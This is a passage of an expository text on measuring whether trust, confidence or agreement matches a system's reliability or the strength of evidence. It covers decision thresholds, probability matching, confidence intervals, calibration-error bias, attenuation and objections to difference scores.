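With a tolerance of 10 points, the assistant has to agree with 70 to 90% of the claims in set A and with 10 to 30% of those in set B. The coin-flipping model now fails on both sets, and the perfect model passes on both. But somebody has to judge how many claims in each set are well supported.

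Some tolerance is sensible because estimates of the referent contain errors and small mismatches are often harmless. Too much tolerance has the same faults as a fixed range. With a tolerance of 30 points, the target would allow 50 to 100% agreement for set A and 0 to 50% for set B, so a model that agreed with half the claims in each set would pass again.

The tolerance can differ above and below the referent. A developer who thinks endorsing bad claims is worse than rejecting good ones might allow 15 points below but only 5 above.

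### What a match requires of the two scales

Equality is the simplest form of match, but it requires a shared scale. Schönbrodt's *Testing fit patterns with polynomial regression models* explains that two measures are commensurable, or directly comparable, only if they have the same content and the same units. Subtracting metres from kilograms makes no sense, and a weight in pounds cannot be compared directly with one in kilograms. The number of days a month that employees travel for work and the number they would like to travel meet both conditions, so a researcher can test whether employees are happiest when they travel exactly as much as they wish, or perhaps one day more.

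Two measures can use the same answer scale and still produce scores that aren't comparable. Schönbrodt imagines a survey in which everybody reports an attitude one point more politically correct than their real one. People whose two attitudes match perfectly would then appear to have a gap of one point. A researcher who squared the difference between the scores, a common measure of misfit, would assume that the best results come at a gap of zero and might miss the effect of a match altogether.

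Some pairs of quantities can have a right combination without any common unit. In Schönbrodt's example, the right amount of smiling depends on how funny the conversation is, and people find both more and less smiling inappropriate. He calls this a fit pattern. For each value of one variable, there is a value of the other that gives the best outcome, and results get worse as the distance from that value grows. In the notation C = m(R), one of his models is

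outcome = c₀ − c₁[C − (sR + k)]²,

where c₁ is positive. The constant s stretches the referent's scale and k shifts it. The researcher estimates both from data on outcomes, and sR + k is then an estimate of the mapping m.

Researchers could look for the right trust score for a system that is right in 83% of cases by giving people systems of varying reliability, recording their trust on a questionnaire from one to seven, and measuring how well they do at a task. The matching score for each level of reliability would be the one that occurs with the best task results.

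The mapping depends on the outcome used to fit it. For example, the trust score that goes with the fastest work may be higher than the one that goes with the fewest mistakes. The model also assumes that m is a straight line and that too much of the construct does as much harm as too little. A mapping fitted to a small dataset may describe mostly noise. Schönbrodt cites a review of 30 studies of person-environment fit in which the curved terms often didn't improve prediction.

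Even if the model fits well, "larger", "smaller" and "equal" have no meaning between the two measures unless their scales are commensurable. We cannot say that a trust score of six is higher than a reliability of 83%, only that it is higher than the trust score associated with the best results at that reliability. A developer therefore cannot tell users to trust a system exactly as much as it is reliable until someone has found a mapping between trust and reliability. An employer can tell staff to travel as much as they would like to without such a mapping, because actual and desired travel are measured on the same scale.

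Researchers have also disagreed about whether a match has to mean equality. Yao and Ma (2023) reanalysed 31 studies of congruence, the usual word for a match in this literature, and found support for an exact match in only three. They advised caution about citing the other 28 as evidence of congruence. Matta and Frank, in *It's Not a Cedar Tree, Therefore It's Not a Tree*, reply that 26 of the 31 studies had explicitly predicted something other than a simple exact match. Many had predicted, for example, that a match between two people's trust would be better than a mismatch and that a match at a high level would be better than one at a low level. By Matta and Frank's count, the original studies and the reanalysis reach different conclusions in nine cases, not 28. Much of this dispute was about which form of match the studies were testing, so anyone who sets a target can avoid a similar dispute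 by stating the form before collecting data.

The weakest form of match requires only that the construct be higher wherever the referent is higher. Norris's correlations between trust in government and the quality of government test this form. Suppose a user gives trust scores of five, six and seven to systems that are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. Her scores rank the systems correctly, which is enough for choosing among them, but she may still trust all of them too much.

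### Matching on average and case by case

A model can have the right rate of agreement and still agree with the wrong claims. The table adds two more models to the example of sets A and B. The rate-matcher agrees with a random 80% of the claims in set A and a random 20% of those in set B. The majority model uses only the fact that most claims in set A are well supported and most in set B are not, so it agrees with every claim in set A and rejects every claim in set B.

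| Model | Agreement in set A | Agreement in set B | Band of 40 to 60% | Tolerance of 10 points | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | Passes | Fails | 50% |
| Perfect model | 80% | 20% | Fails | Passes | 100% |
| Rate-matcher | 80% | 20% | Fails | Passes | 68% |
| Majority model | 100% | 0% | Fails | Fails | 80% |

The rate-matcher passes the tolerance test because it matches the referent on average within each set, but only the perfect model matches it case by case. If the developer pooled the two sets, even the coin-flipper would match the referent on average, since it agrees with 50% of the claims and 50% are well supported.

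Checking an average match within smaller groups makes it harder to achieve by luck or guesswork. For example, dividing set A by topic would expose the rate-matcher if claims about medicine were better supported than claims about history. But smaller groups give noisier results. If a model agrees with each claim with 80% probability, its observed rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points in a group of 100 claims and about 13 in a group of 10.

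An average match is good enough when errors in opposite directions cancel out. A person's food intake needs to match their energy use over weeks but not every hour, because the body stores energy. An average match isn't enough for trust, because trusting an autopilot too little on Tuesday doesn't make up for trusting it too much on Monday.

Confidence can match accuracy only across a group of claims, and the choice of group matters, as the easy profiles in Oskamp's study showed.

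### Why acts need a threshold

In the table, the majority model gets more verdicts right than the rate-matcher, although it fails the tolerance test and the rate-matcher passes. This is because agreeing with a claim, when the only alternative is to reject it, is an act and not an attitude. An attitude such as confidence comes in degrees, so it can be 80%, but a verdict on one claim has to be yes or no. Someone who can't tell the claims in set A apart does best to say yes to all of them.

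The same is true of reliance. Suppose a person and a system each choose between two options, and the system is right in 70% of their disagreements. Since there are only two options, the person is right in the other 30%. If the person follows the system in a random 70% of disagreements, the share of correct choices is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Always following the system gives the right decision in 70% of disagreements. Following it with probability q gives 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which increases with q, so the best choice is q = 1. If the system were right in only 30% of disagreements, the rate would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the best choice would be q = 0. The best rate of reliance therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the system's reliability in disagreements passes 50%. This rule is still a mapping m from a referent to a construct, but its graph is a step instead of a diagonal line.

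Someone who always follows a system that is right 70% of the time should still believe it has a 70% chance of being right each time. So an observer cannot conclude that a person trusts a fallible system too much just because they always follow it. The observer would have to ask the person how likely they think the system is to be right.

A reliance rate of 70% can also be excellent. A person who could tell exactly which disagreements the system would get right would follow it in those and no others, which is 70% of them, and would always choose correctly. Her rate of reliance would be the same as that of the person who follows at random and gets 58%. What she has done is to apply the threshold to each case separately, where the chance that the system is right is sometimes near 1 and sometimes near 0. (A fuller decision-theoretic account of reliance also allows for people whose own accuracy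 varies.)

### People often match when they should choose

Probability matching is psychologists' name for the strategy that gives 58%, and many people use it. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy in human and non-human primates*, paid people to predict which of two or three shapes would bring a reward. When one shape brought the reward 70% of the time, people chose it about 70% of the time over the first 60 of their 240 predictions, and more often as the experiment went on. They moved further towards always choosing it when there were three shapes than when there were two.

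Telling people that outcomes are random doesn't eliminate probability matching. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, asked 162 students to predict 500 times whether a square would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 75% of the time. The researchers told the students that the sequence was completely random and paid them a cent for each correct prediction. Always choosing the top would be right 75% of the time, while matching would be right only 62.5% of the time. Yet in the last 100 predictions, only 57 of the students chose the top at least 95% of the time. The small payments may not explain this, since Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found strong evidence of matching with real monetary payoffs.

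The loss in accuracy can be large. In an experiment described in *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, participants predicted the stimulus correctly only 42% of the time, although they could have been right 60% of the time by always predicting the most frequent one.

Researchers still dispute why people match. Some think matching is an intuitive first response that people replace only after some effort. In support, Saldana and colleagues cite work by Koehler and James, who found that people were more likely to choose the better option every time if someone had explained that strategy to them. Even many of those who matched could recognise afterwards that the other strategy was better.

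Others think that people match because they look for patterns in the sequence. This would explain why Saldana and colleagues found less matching with three shapes, where a search for patterns is harder. They also found that baboons, given a similar task, usually chose the best option every time, but stopped doing so when mistakes had milder consequences. A well-known experiment supporting the pattern theory, with only 10 people per group, found that people matched less while they were busy with a memory task, presumably because they had less attention to spare for patterns. Schulze and colleagues repeated it with more than five times as many people and found no such effect.

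*Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* proposes that people match because they keep trying both options and give extra weight to recent results, which would make matching more reasonable. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* points out that it is useful to keep trying an option that used to be worse if the chances may have changed. Something close to matching is the best strategy if a reward, once available, stays there until someone collects it. A user might therefore have a good reason to reject a system's advice occasionally, to find out whether the system has become worse. But this reason applies only if the user learns more by rejecting the advice than by following it. The students in the experiment by Schulze and colleagues saw where the square appeared whatever they predicted, so they could have learned just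 as much by choosing the top every time.

To meet a target of following a 70% reliable system 70% of the time, people would therefore have to make a mistake that many already make. Koehler and James's result suggests that explaining the threshold rule to users would help more.

### When one error costs more than the other

The threshold is 50% only if both errors cost the same. Let p be the probability that the system is right when it disagrees with the person, let a be the cost of following wrong advice, and let b be the cost of ignoring right advice. Following the system then has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pb. The person should follow the system if

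p > a / (a + b).

If following wrong advice is as bad as ignoring right advice, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the person should ignore a system that is right in 70% of disagreements. If ignoring right advice is four times as bad as following wrong advice, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the person should follow the system even when it is probably wrong.

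For example, an app tells a walker that a mushroom is edible, while she thinks it is poisonous. The app is right in 70% of such disagreements. If being poisoned is 100 times as bad as missing a snack, she should eat the mushroom only if the probability that it is edible is above 100/101, or about 99%. She should therefore leave it, but if someone asks her how likely it is to be edible, she should still say 70%. Someone who saw only that she never follows the app's advice might wrongly conclude that she trusts it too little.

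Putting the caution into the stated probability instead, as the forecasters in Salt Lake City may have done when they overstated the chance of rain, harms people whose costs differ from the ones the forecaster had in mind. Suppose cancelling an outdoor concert costs the organiser £3,000 if the day is dry, and holding it costs her £7,000 if it rains. She should cancel if the chance of rain is above 30%. The true chance is 20%, but the forecaster says 40% to be safe, so she cancels. Her expected loss is 0.8 × £3,000 = £2,400, whereas holding the concert would have had an expected loss of 0.2 × £7,000 = £1,400. Her threshold already allowed for the cost of rain, and the forecaster allowed for it again. With an honest forecast of 20%, she and everyone else who uses it could each apply their own threshold.

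Some decisions are about how much to do, such as how many vaccine doses a clinic should order. Unequal costs change the right amount, but again not the belief. Suppose a clinic expects to need between 40 and 60 doses, with every number in that range equally likely. If each missing dose costs three times as much as each surplus one, the clinic should order enough to have a 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, chance of meeting its needs, which is about 55 doses. Its best estimate of the number it will need is still 50.

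## Estimating the quantity to be matched

The walker with the mushroom app knew that the app was right in 70% of disagreements, but real users rarely know such a number. People have to estimate a system's reliability, the chance that a particular answer is right, or the strength of a piece of evidence, because they can't observe these quantities directly. A bad estimate can make a good match look like a mismatch, or the reverse.

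### How many cases it takes

Suppose a law firm checks 50 of an assistant's answers and finds that 40 are right. The firm's best estimate of the assistant's reliability is 80%, but another 50 answers would probably have given a slightly different figure. The 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The method used to calculate it gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. If one lawyer thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time and another thinks 87%, this check can't rule out either estimate, because both fall within the interval.

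The interval comes from a formula that Wilson published in 1927. If p is the observed share of right answers and n is the number of answers, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The simpler formula in most introductory courses, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 69 to 91% for the same data. It is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. If all 50 answers had been right, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would give 93 to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared such formulas on simulated tests of language models and found that the simple kind performs badly when a test has few questions. It recommends Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval.

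Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many answers. To estimate a reliability of around 80% to within 3 percentage points, the firm would have to check about 700 answers.

All these figures assume that the answers are independent, but ten answers to each of five questions are not. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how language models reason in games, and many of its trials were not independent either because they shared a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of trials to account for this widened the four intervals for single models by a median factor of 4.1. Intervals that wide would be expected from about a seventeenth as many independent trials.

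### Which cases to count

A system's reliability varies with the class of cases. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on eight sets of mathematics questions. It got 94% right on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 35% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students. The average over the eight sets was 59%. Someone who used the model only for competition problems and expected it to be right 59% of the time would trust it far too much.

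Even overall accuracy can be calculated in more than one way. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on maintaining industrial equipment, reports accuracy both pooled over about 5,000 questions and averaged over 16 kinds of equipment. The average weights each kind equally, however few questions it has. It suits a technician who is equally likely to work on any of them, but its interval is about twice as wide as the pooled figure's, and it can't separate the top three models.

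Narrower classes are more relevant but leave fewer cases to count. The threshold rule for reliance, for example, depends on how reliable the system is when it and its users disagree. Suppose the lawyers had disagreed with 12 of the 50 answers, each on a yes-or-no question, and the assistant was right in eight of them. The interval for its reliability in disagreements then runs from 39% to 86%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which falls inside that interval, so the firm still can't tell whether its lawyers should follow the assistant or themselves.

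A compromise is to pull the figure for a narrow class towards the overall one. If the assistant is right 80% of the time overall but got only three out of five tax questions right, a sensible estimate for tax is

w × 60% + (1 − w) × 80%, where w = V/(V + S).

V is the variance of true reliability between topics, and S is the sampling variance of the figure for tax. If topics typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, V is 0.01. With five questions, S is about 0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032, which makes w about 0.24 and the estimate 75%. If the assistant had instead got 30 out of 50 questions right, w would be about 0.76 and the estimate 65%.

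Users also have to be able to recognise the class when they decide whether to rely on the assistant. The class "questions that the assistant gets wrong" has a reliability of zero, but users can't tell in advance which questions belong to it.

People who write a test also choose a class, even if unintentionally. Some psychologists argue that people look overconfident because quizzes contain too many questions with surprising answers. In a review of research on confidence, Harvey (1997) reports that some overconfidence remains even after researchers fix this problem.

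### When an estimate goes out of date

A system's reliability can change when its users start asking different questions, even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of history questions and 60% of medical questions correctly. If four-fifths of its questions are about history and the rest are about medicine, its reliability is 84%. If those proportions are reversed, its reliability falls to 66%. The developer can correct the estimate by reweighting the topics to match the new mix, as long as the assistant's accuracy on each topic hasn't changed.

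Users' estimates of a model's accuracy may not hold after the model changes. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 70% on similar held-out mathematics questions but fell from 53% to 29% on a test of general reasoning. Users who kept their old estimates would trust the new version slightly too little in mathematics and far too much in general reasoning.

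The way people reach a model can also matter. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) ran models 30 times in each condition, through both a programming interface and the ordinary user interface. For one indicator of how Claude responded, the 95% interval was 0 to 11% through the programming interface and 56 to 86% through the user interface. The study used only one scenario and states that its intervals don't support conclusions about others. More runs of the same scenario would have narrowed the intervals without providing evidence about other scenarios.

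### The probability behind one answer

A single answer, right or wrong, can't show whether a stated confidence of 70% was correct. The usual solution is to sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 60 to 70%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is an estimate of the calibration error.

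In small samples, this estimate is usually too high for a well-calibrated model. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers a confidence of 70%. By chance, six or nine may be right, and the average distance between the observed share of right answers and 70% is 11 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the average distance would be about one point. Positive and negative gaps don't cancel out, because the estimate uses only their size.

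For squared gaps, a bin whose true rate is p adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected error of a perfectly calibrated model, where n is the total number of answers across all bins. This bias therefore grows with the number of bins, B, and Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give it as B/n, leaving out constants. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 200 answers, spread evenly over ten confidence levels from 5% to 95%, its typical measured error would be about 9 percentage points. With 20,000 answers, it would be about 0.9 percentage points.

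In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues found the same problem with realistic data. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with confidence scores like those of a real one. With 15 bins and 200 images, the standard method systematically produced large error estimates. In another simulation, they needed over 10,000 samples to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. A measured error above zero therefore does not by itself show that a model is miscalibrated.

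Wide bins cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 80% confidence to an equal number of claims that are true 60% of the time. In a bin that contains both groups, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. Kumar and colleagues measured a model's error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as about 2% with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large.

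The number of bins is therefore a compromise, and Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper limits on the bias and the number of bins that minimises it. Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias when bins hold equal numbers of answers than when they cover equal ranges of confidence. Many models give most of their answers very high confidence, so bins of equal width put most answers in the top bins and very few in the rest.

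One can also subtract the expected bias. For each bin, the corrected estimate that Kumar and colleagues recommend is

(s − y)² − y(1 − y)/(k − 1),

where s is the stated confidence, y the share of right answers and k the number of answers in the bin. If a model gives 20 answers a confidence of 70% and 16 are right, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is about 0.0084. What remains corresponds to a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 10. This estimator comes from meteorology, and Kumar and colleagues proved that the sample it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected one needs a sample that grows in proportion to that number.

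*V-ECE* (2026) fits a curve of accuracy against confidence instead of using bins. To estimate the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, the curve only has to show whether each stated confidence is too high or too low, because the size is calculated from the outcomes. For example, if answers given 80% confidence are right 65% of the time, a curve that wrongly puts their accuracy at 75% causes no bias, because it still shows that the confidence is too high.

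### Repeated attempts at one question

A language model can also answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier attempts. (People can't, and a day's weather happens only once.) Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times and used the results to build targets for its stated confidence. The obvious target is the question's success rate, q, but this gives right and wrong answers to a question the same confidence. They therefore mixed it equally with the single outcome, z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

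target = 0.5q + 0.5z.

If the model solves a question in 20 of its 50 attempts, q is 0.4. Each right answer gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong answer gets 0.2. The average target over the 50 answers is still 0.4, so mixing in the outcome doesn't change the overall level. The variance of the targets is 75% lower than the variance of the outcomes alone.

The disadvantage is that the target can be too low for an unusually good answer and too high for an unusually bad one. Suppose the model's success rate on a question is 40%, but in one attempt it reasons so carefully that its answer has a 90% chance of being right. Wang and colleagues' formula gives that answer an expected target of only 65.5%.

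The model solved many questions every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. But even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate of 93%. Wang and colleagues then chose the same number of answers for each target value, to avoid teaching the model mostly extreme confidence. As a result, the average target no longer has to equal the success rate, though they report that calibration remained comparable.

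A success rate also depends on how the attempts are made. Wang and colleagues collected attempts at a temperature of 1.0 but tested the trained models at 0.6. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, so a question that the model solves 40% of the time at one setting may be solved more or less often at another.

Repeated attempts are less informative when nobody knows the right answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers to a question by meaning and calculate a confidence score from how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The score is 1 if every answer means the same thing, even if that answer is wrong. Yu and colleagues point out that rewarding only correct answers during training doesn't discourage a model from repeating one mistake, because all wrong answers earn the same reward. Agreement between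 attempts is therefore another measure of the model's confidence, and it still has to be compared with accuracy.

### Estimating the strength of evidence

Likelihood ratios are easiest to estimate for sources with a known record. If a source is right about 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones, its judgment that a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 moves a belief from 50% to 80%, or from 10% to 31%. Sampling error in the record also affects the estimated ratio. If the 80% comes from 40 right answers out of 50, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.

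A single accuracy figure isn't enough if a source isn't equally accurate on true and false claims. If a source endorses 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A source's record supports a ratio for its typical claim, not for a particular argument. Combining sources also requires knowing whether they are independent, which their individual records don't show. Two sources that each have a ratio of 4 have a joint ratio of 16 if they are independent, but only 4 if one copied the other.

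Experts can rate arguments and documents that have no track record. If they rate one document 4 out of 5 and another 2, an assistant should change its belief more in response to the first, but the ratings don't show how much more. Data from past cases can convert ratings into likelihood ratios. If 30 of 100 true claims were supported by a document rated 4, and so were 10 of 100 false claims, a rating of 4 has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Agreement among several experts shows that the ratings are precise, but the experts may all be making the same mistake.

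The easiest method is to elicit the estimates from the model itself. Suppose it assigns a piece of information a probability of 60% if a claim is true and 20% if the claim is false. The ratio is then 3, so a model that began at 50% should end at 75%. If it moves to 95% when a user supplies the information, the update is inconsistent with its own estimates. BASIL, a method for measuring sycophancy, uses a model's own probabilities in this way. This comparison can show that a model is inconsistent but not that it is right, because a model might overestimate the evidential weight of everything its users say and then update exactly as those estimates imply.

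### Before and after the outcome

Suppose a user sees a notice at a station saying that a railway line is closed, and tells an assistant that it is. Such notices are almost always correct. The assistant agrees, but the notice turns out to be left over from last week. Another user dreams that a share price will rise, and tells the assistant that it will. The assistant agrees, and the price rises. Given the evidence each user had, the assistant agreed by the right amount about the railway and by far too much about the share, even though the first claim was false and the second was true. Hume likewise held that belief should be proportioned to the evidence.

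Scoring single cases by their outcomes would reward an assistant for agreeing with lucky guesses. It would also penalize errors the assistant couldn't have avoided. If a source is right 80% of the time and nothing distinguishes its mistakes, an assistant that follows the evidence will lean the wrong way in 20 of 100 cases.

Outcomes are still useful for checking how strong a class of evidence is. If only 70% of station notices turn out to be correct, the estimate of their strength was too high, and the assistant should agree less readily next time. That doesn't make its earlier agreement sycophantic, unless it could have known the notices were this unreliable.

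The developer has to decide, in part, what counts as something the assistant could have known. An assistant that can search the web might have found the railway's announcement in seconds, so "available" could mean what the user supplied or what the assistant could easily have looked up. Whoever rates the evidence should not know the outcome. This is harder to ensure when the rater is a language model, because its training data may contain the outcome if the event happened long enough ago.

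### What error in the referent does

Suppose there are four systems, two that are right 70% of the time and two that are right 90% of the time. Users know these rates exactly, so their trust, expressed as the probability they assign to a system being right, matches its reliability. A researcher's estimate of each system's reliability is off by 10 percentage points.

| True reliability | Researcher's estimate | Users' trust | Apparent error in trust |
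|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 10 points too high |
| 70% | 80% | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 10 points too high |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 10 points too low |

As the estimate rises from 60% to 100%, trust rises only from 70% to 90%. (The two systems with estimates of 80% have an average trust of 80%.) The slope is 20/40, or 0.5, but a perfect match should have a slope of 1. The researcher would conclude that users trust the worst system too much and the best one too little, and might try to correct users who have made no mistake.

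Statisticians call this attenuation. If the errors are random, the slope is multiplied by V/(V + S), where V is the variance of the true referent and S is the variance of the error in its estimates. In the table both variances are 100 square points, so the factor is one half, the same as the weight for the tax questions. With 50 answers per system and reliabilities around 80%, the error has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. If the systems' true reliabilities have a similar standard deviation, a perfect match will again appear as a slope of about 0.5. Attenuation is therefore worst when researchers compare systems that are about equally reliable.

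The result also depends on which quantity the researcher groups by. If the researcher groups the same four systems by trust instead, the apparent mismatch disappears, because the systems that users trust at 70% have an average estimate of 70% and those they trust at 90% have an average estimate of 90%.

### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Two groups of psychologists reached opposite conclusions about confidence, partly because they started from different quantities. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions started from the objective probability, for example that a handful of coloured chips came from one bag and not another, and looked at the average probability people stated. People's answers were usually not extreme enough, which suggests underconfidence. Calibration researchers started from the stated probability, looked at how often people were right, and generally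 found overconfidence.

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data can show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both effects with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgements before they state them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A judge considers 200 claims that each have a 90% chance of being true and 200 that each have a 10% chance. She always knows which kind each claim is, but for a quarter of them she absent-mindedly writes down the wrong number.

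| | She writes 90% | She writes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a 90% chance | 150 | 50 |
| Claims with a 10% chance | 50 | 150 |

For the claims with a 90% chance, her average stated probability is (150 × 90% + 50 × 10%)/200 = 70%, so she looks underconfident. Of the claims she gave 90%, (150 × 90% + 50 × 10%)/200 = 70% are true, so she looks overconfident. In fact her judgement is perfect but she is careless, so advice to be bolder or more modest would not help.

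Someone who acts on her numbers, by contrast, should treat her 90% as 70%, because claims she puts at 90% are true only 70% of the time, whatever the cause. Starting from stated confidence is therefore the right way to decide how to use a forecast, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the forecaster.

Harvey objects that those who explain overconfidence by random error appear to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists first set out to explain. The judge in the example states 50% on average, and 50% of her claims are true, so she isn't overconfident overall. Oskamp's undergraduates were overconfident overall, and random error can't explain this if it averages out to zero, because it then creates no gap between average confidence and accuracy.

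Language models' confidence is also noisy. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained to state its confidence gave different confidence numbers in responses that contained the same answer. Asking the model several times and averaging the numbers would remove some of that noise.

### Reducing the error and allowing for it

Measuring the referent again has the same benefit. If error variance equals true variance, averaging two independent estimates raises the slope for a perfect match from 0.5 to 0.67, and averaging four raises it to 0.8. A researcher can also use one estimate to sort the systems and a fresh one to measure the gap. Of the four systems, the one first estimated at 60% would average 70% on fresh estimates, which matches its users' level of trust.

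Two sets of estimates also let the researcher correct the slope. Because their random errors are unrelated, the covariance between the sets estimates V, and dividing it by the variance of a single set gives V/(V + S). Dividing the observed slope by this fraction undoes the attenuation. If the fraction is 0.5, an observed slope of 0.5 becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1, but the uncertainty in the slope also doubles. And if the researcher uses 0.5 when the fraction is really 0.8, a perfect match will have an observed slope of 0.8 and a "corrected" slope of 1.6.

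A similar method can correct for graders' mistakes. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B itself to mark answers to one set of trivia questions. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time would appear to be right 0.9 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 73% of the time. Someone who has checked a sample of the grader's verdicts by hand can estimate the two acceptance rates and use them to work backwards from 73% to 80%.

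The remaining error should be reported as an interval on the gap, because the target limits the gap. If the law firm's assistant had stated an average confidence of 88% on the 50 questions, the gap would be 8 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 21. The assistant may be perfectly calibrated on average or badly overconfident, so the firm can't say whether it meets a tolerance of 10 points. With 400 right answers out of 500, the interval would run from about 5 to 12 points. The firm could then conclude that the assistant is overconfident, but still couldn't say whether it meets the tolerance. For errors averaged over many levels of confidence, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval from squared gaps, though grouping answers by confidence still leaves a small bias if the model is miscalibrated.

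None of these methods removes an error that affects every estimate alike, such as a wrong answer key. Errors that the construct and the referent share are worse, because they can create a match. For example, the public mood might influence measures of both trust in government and governance quality, making the two match.

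## Measuring how far apart the two quantities are

Once someone has estimated the construct and its referent, the obvious measure of a mismatch is the difference between them. A signed difference keeps the direction, so too much trust, for example, is positive and too little is negative. An absolute difference keeps only the size. A squared difference also drops the sign, and doubling the gap quadruples it.

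The choice between signed and absolute gaps matters when they are averaged. Suppose a system's reliability is 0.7, half its users trust it at 0.9, and the other half trust it at 0.5. The mean signed gap is zero because the errors cancel, but the mean absolute gap is 0.2. Someone who reported only the signed average would call these users' trust perfectly calibrated, although none of them is right. If all the users trusted the system at 0.9, the absolute average would still be 0.2 but the signed average would rise to 0.2, so both are worth reporting.

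Squaring matters when errors differ in size. If four users are each off by 0.2, the mean absolute gap is 0.2 and the mean squared gap is 0.04. If three of them are exactly right and the fourth is off by 0.8, the mean absolute gap is still 0.2, but the mean squared gap is 0.16. Squares therefore suit cases where one large error does more harm than several small ones. They also separate an error that everybody shares from disagreement between people:

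mean squared gap = (mean signed gap)² + variance of the gaps.

When all users trust the system at 0.9, the whole 0.04 comes from the shared error, and a single announcement could correct it. When half trust it at 0.9 and half at 0.5, the whole 0.04 comes from the variance, and the same announcement would help the first half and harm the second.

### Objections to difference scores

Work psychologists often calculate the gap between a person and a job and use it to predict outcomes such as satisfaction. Edwards argues in *Ten Difference Score Myths* that they should stop doing this.

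One objection is that subtraction loses information. An employee whose job has 2 points of variety and who wants 3 gets the same score as one who has 6 and wants 7, though their working lives may be very different.

Subtraction also relies on untested assumptions. Many researchers found that employees were more satisfied the more their experience of a job exceeded their expectations, and took this as evidence that expectations matter. But Edwards reports that when studies entered the two measures separately, satisfaction depended on experience regardless of expectations. An invented example in which satisfaction equals experience shows how the mistake arises.

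| Experience | Expectation | Difference | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

As the difference rises from −4 to 0 to 4, average satisfaction rises from 2 to 4 to 6. The difference predicts satisfaction only because experience is one of its two terms.

The last objection concerns measurement precision, the share of the variance in a set of scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. Suppose scores for actual and desired variety each have a variance of 100, of which 20 is independent random error, so each has a precision of 0.8. If the scores correlate at 0.6, the variance of their difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 60 = 80. Random error contributes 40 of this, so the difference has a precision of only 0.5. Precision falls further as the true scores match more closely, and if everyone's matched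 exactly, the observed differences would consist entirely of error.

Some researchers avoid subtraction by asking people whether they have too much or too little of something, as the scale for rating leaders did. Edwards argues that this only makes the respondent do the subtraction, and that respondents don't seem to do it consistently. He reanalysed a 1989 survey in which people had rated the actual amount, the wanted amount and the discrepancy for 13 aspects of a job. If they had subtracted, the two amounts would have predicted the discrepancy almost perfectly, with equal and opposite weights. The weights fitted this pattern for only five aspects, and the two amounts explained a median of 28% of the variance in the discrepancy ratings.

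Sorting people into overestimators, underestimators and accurate judges is worse still. According to Edwards, splitting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups reduces the variance it explains by about 26%, which loses as much statistical power as discarding about 28% of the sample.

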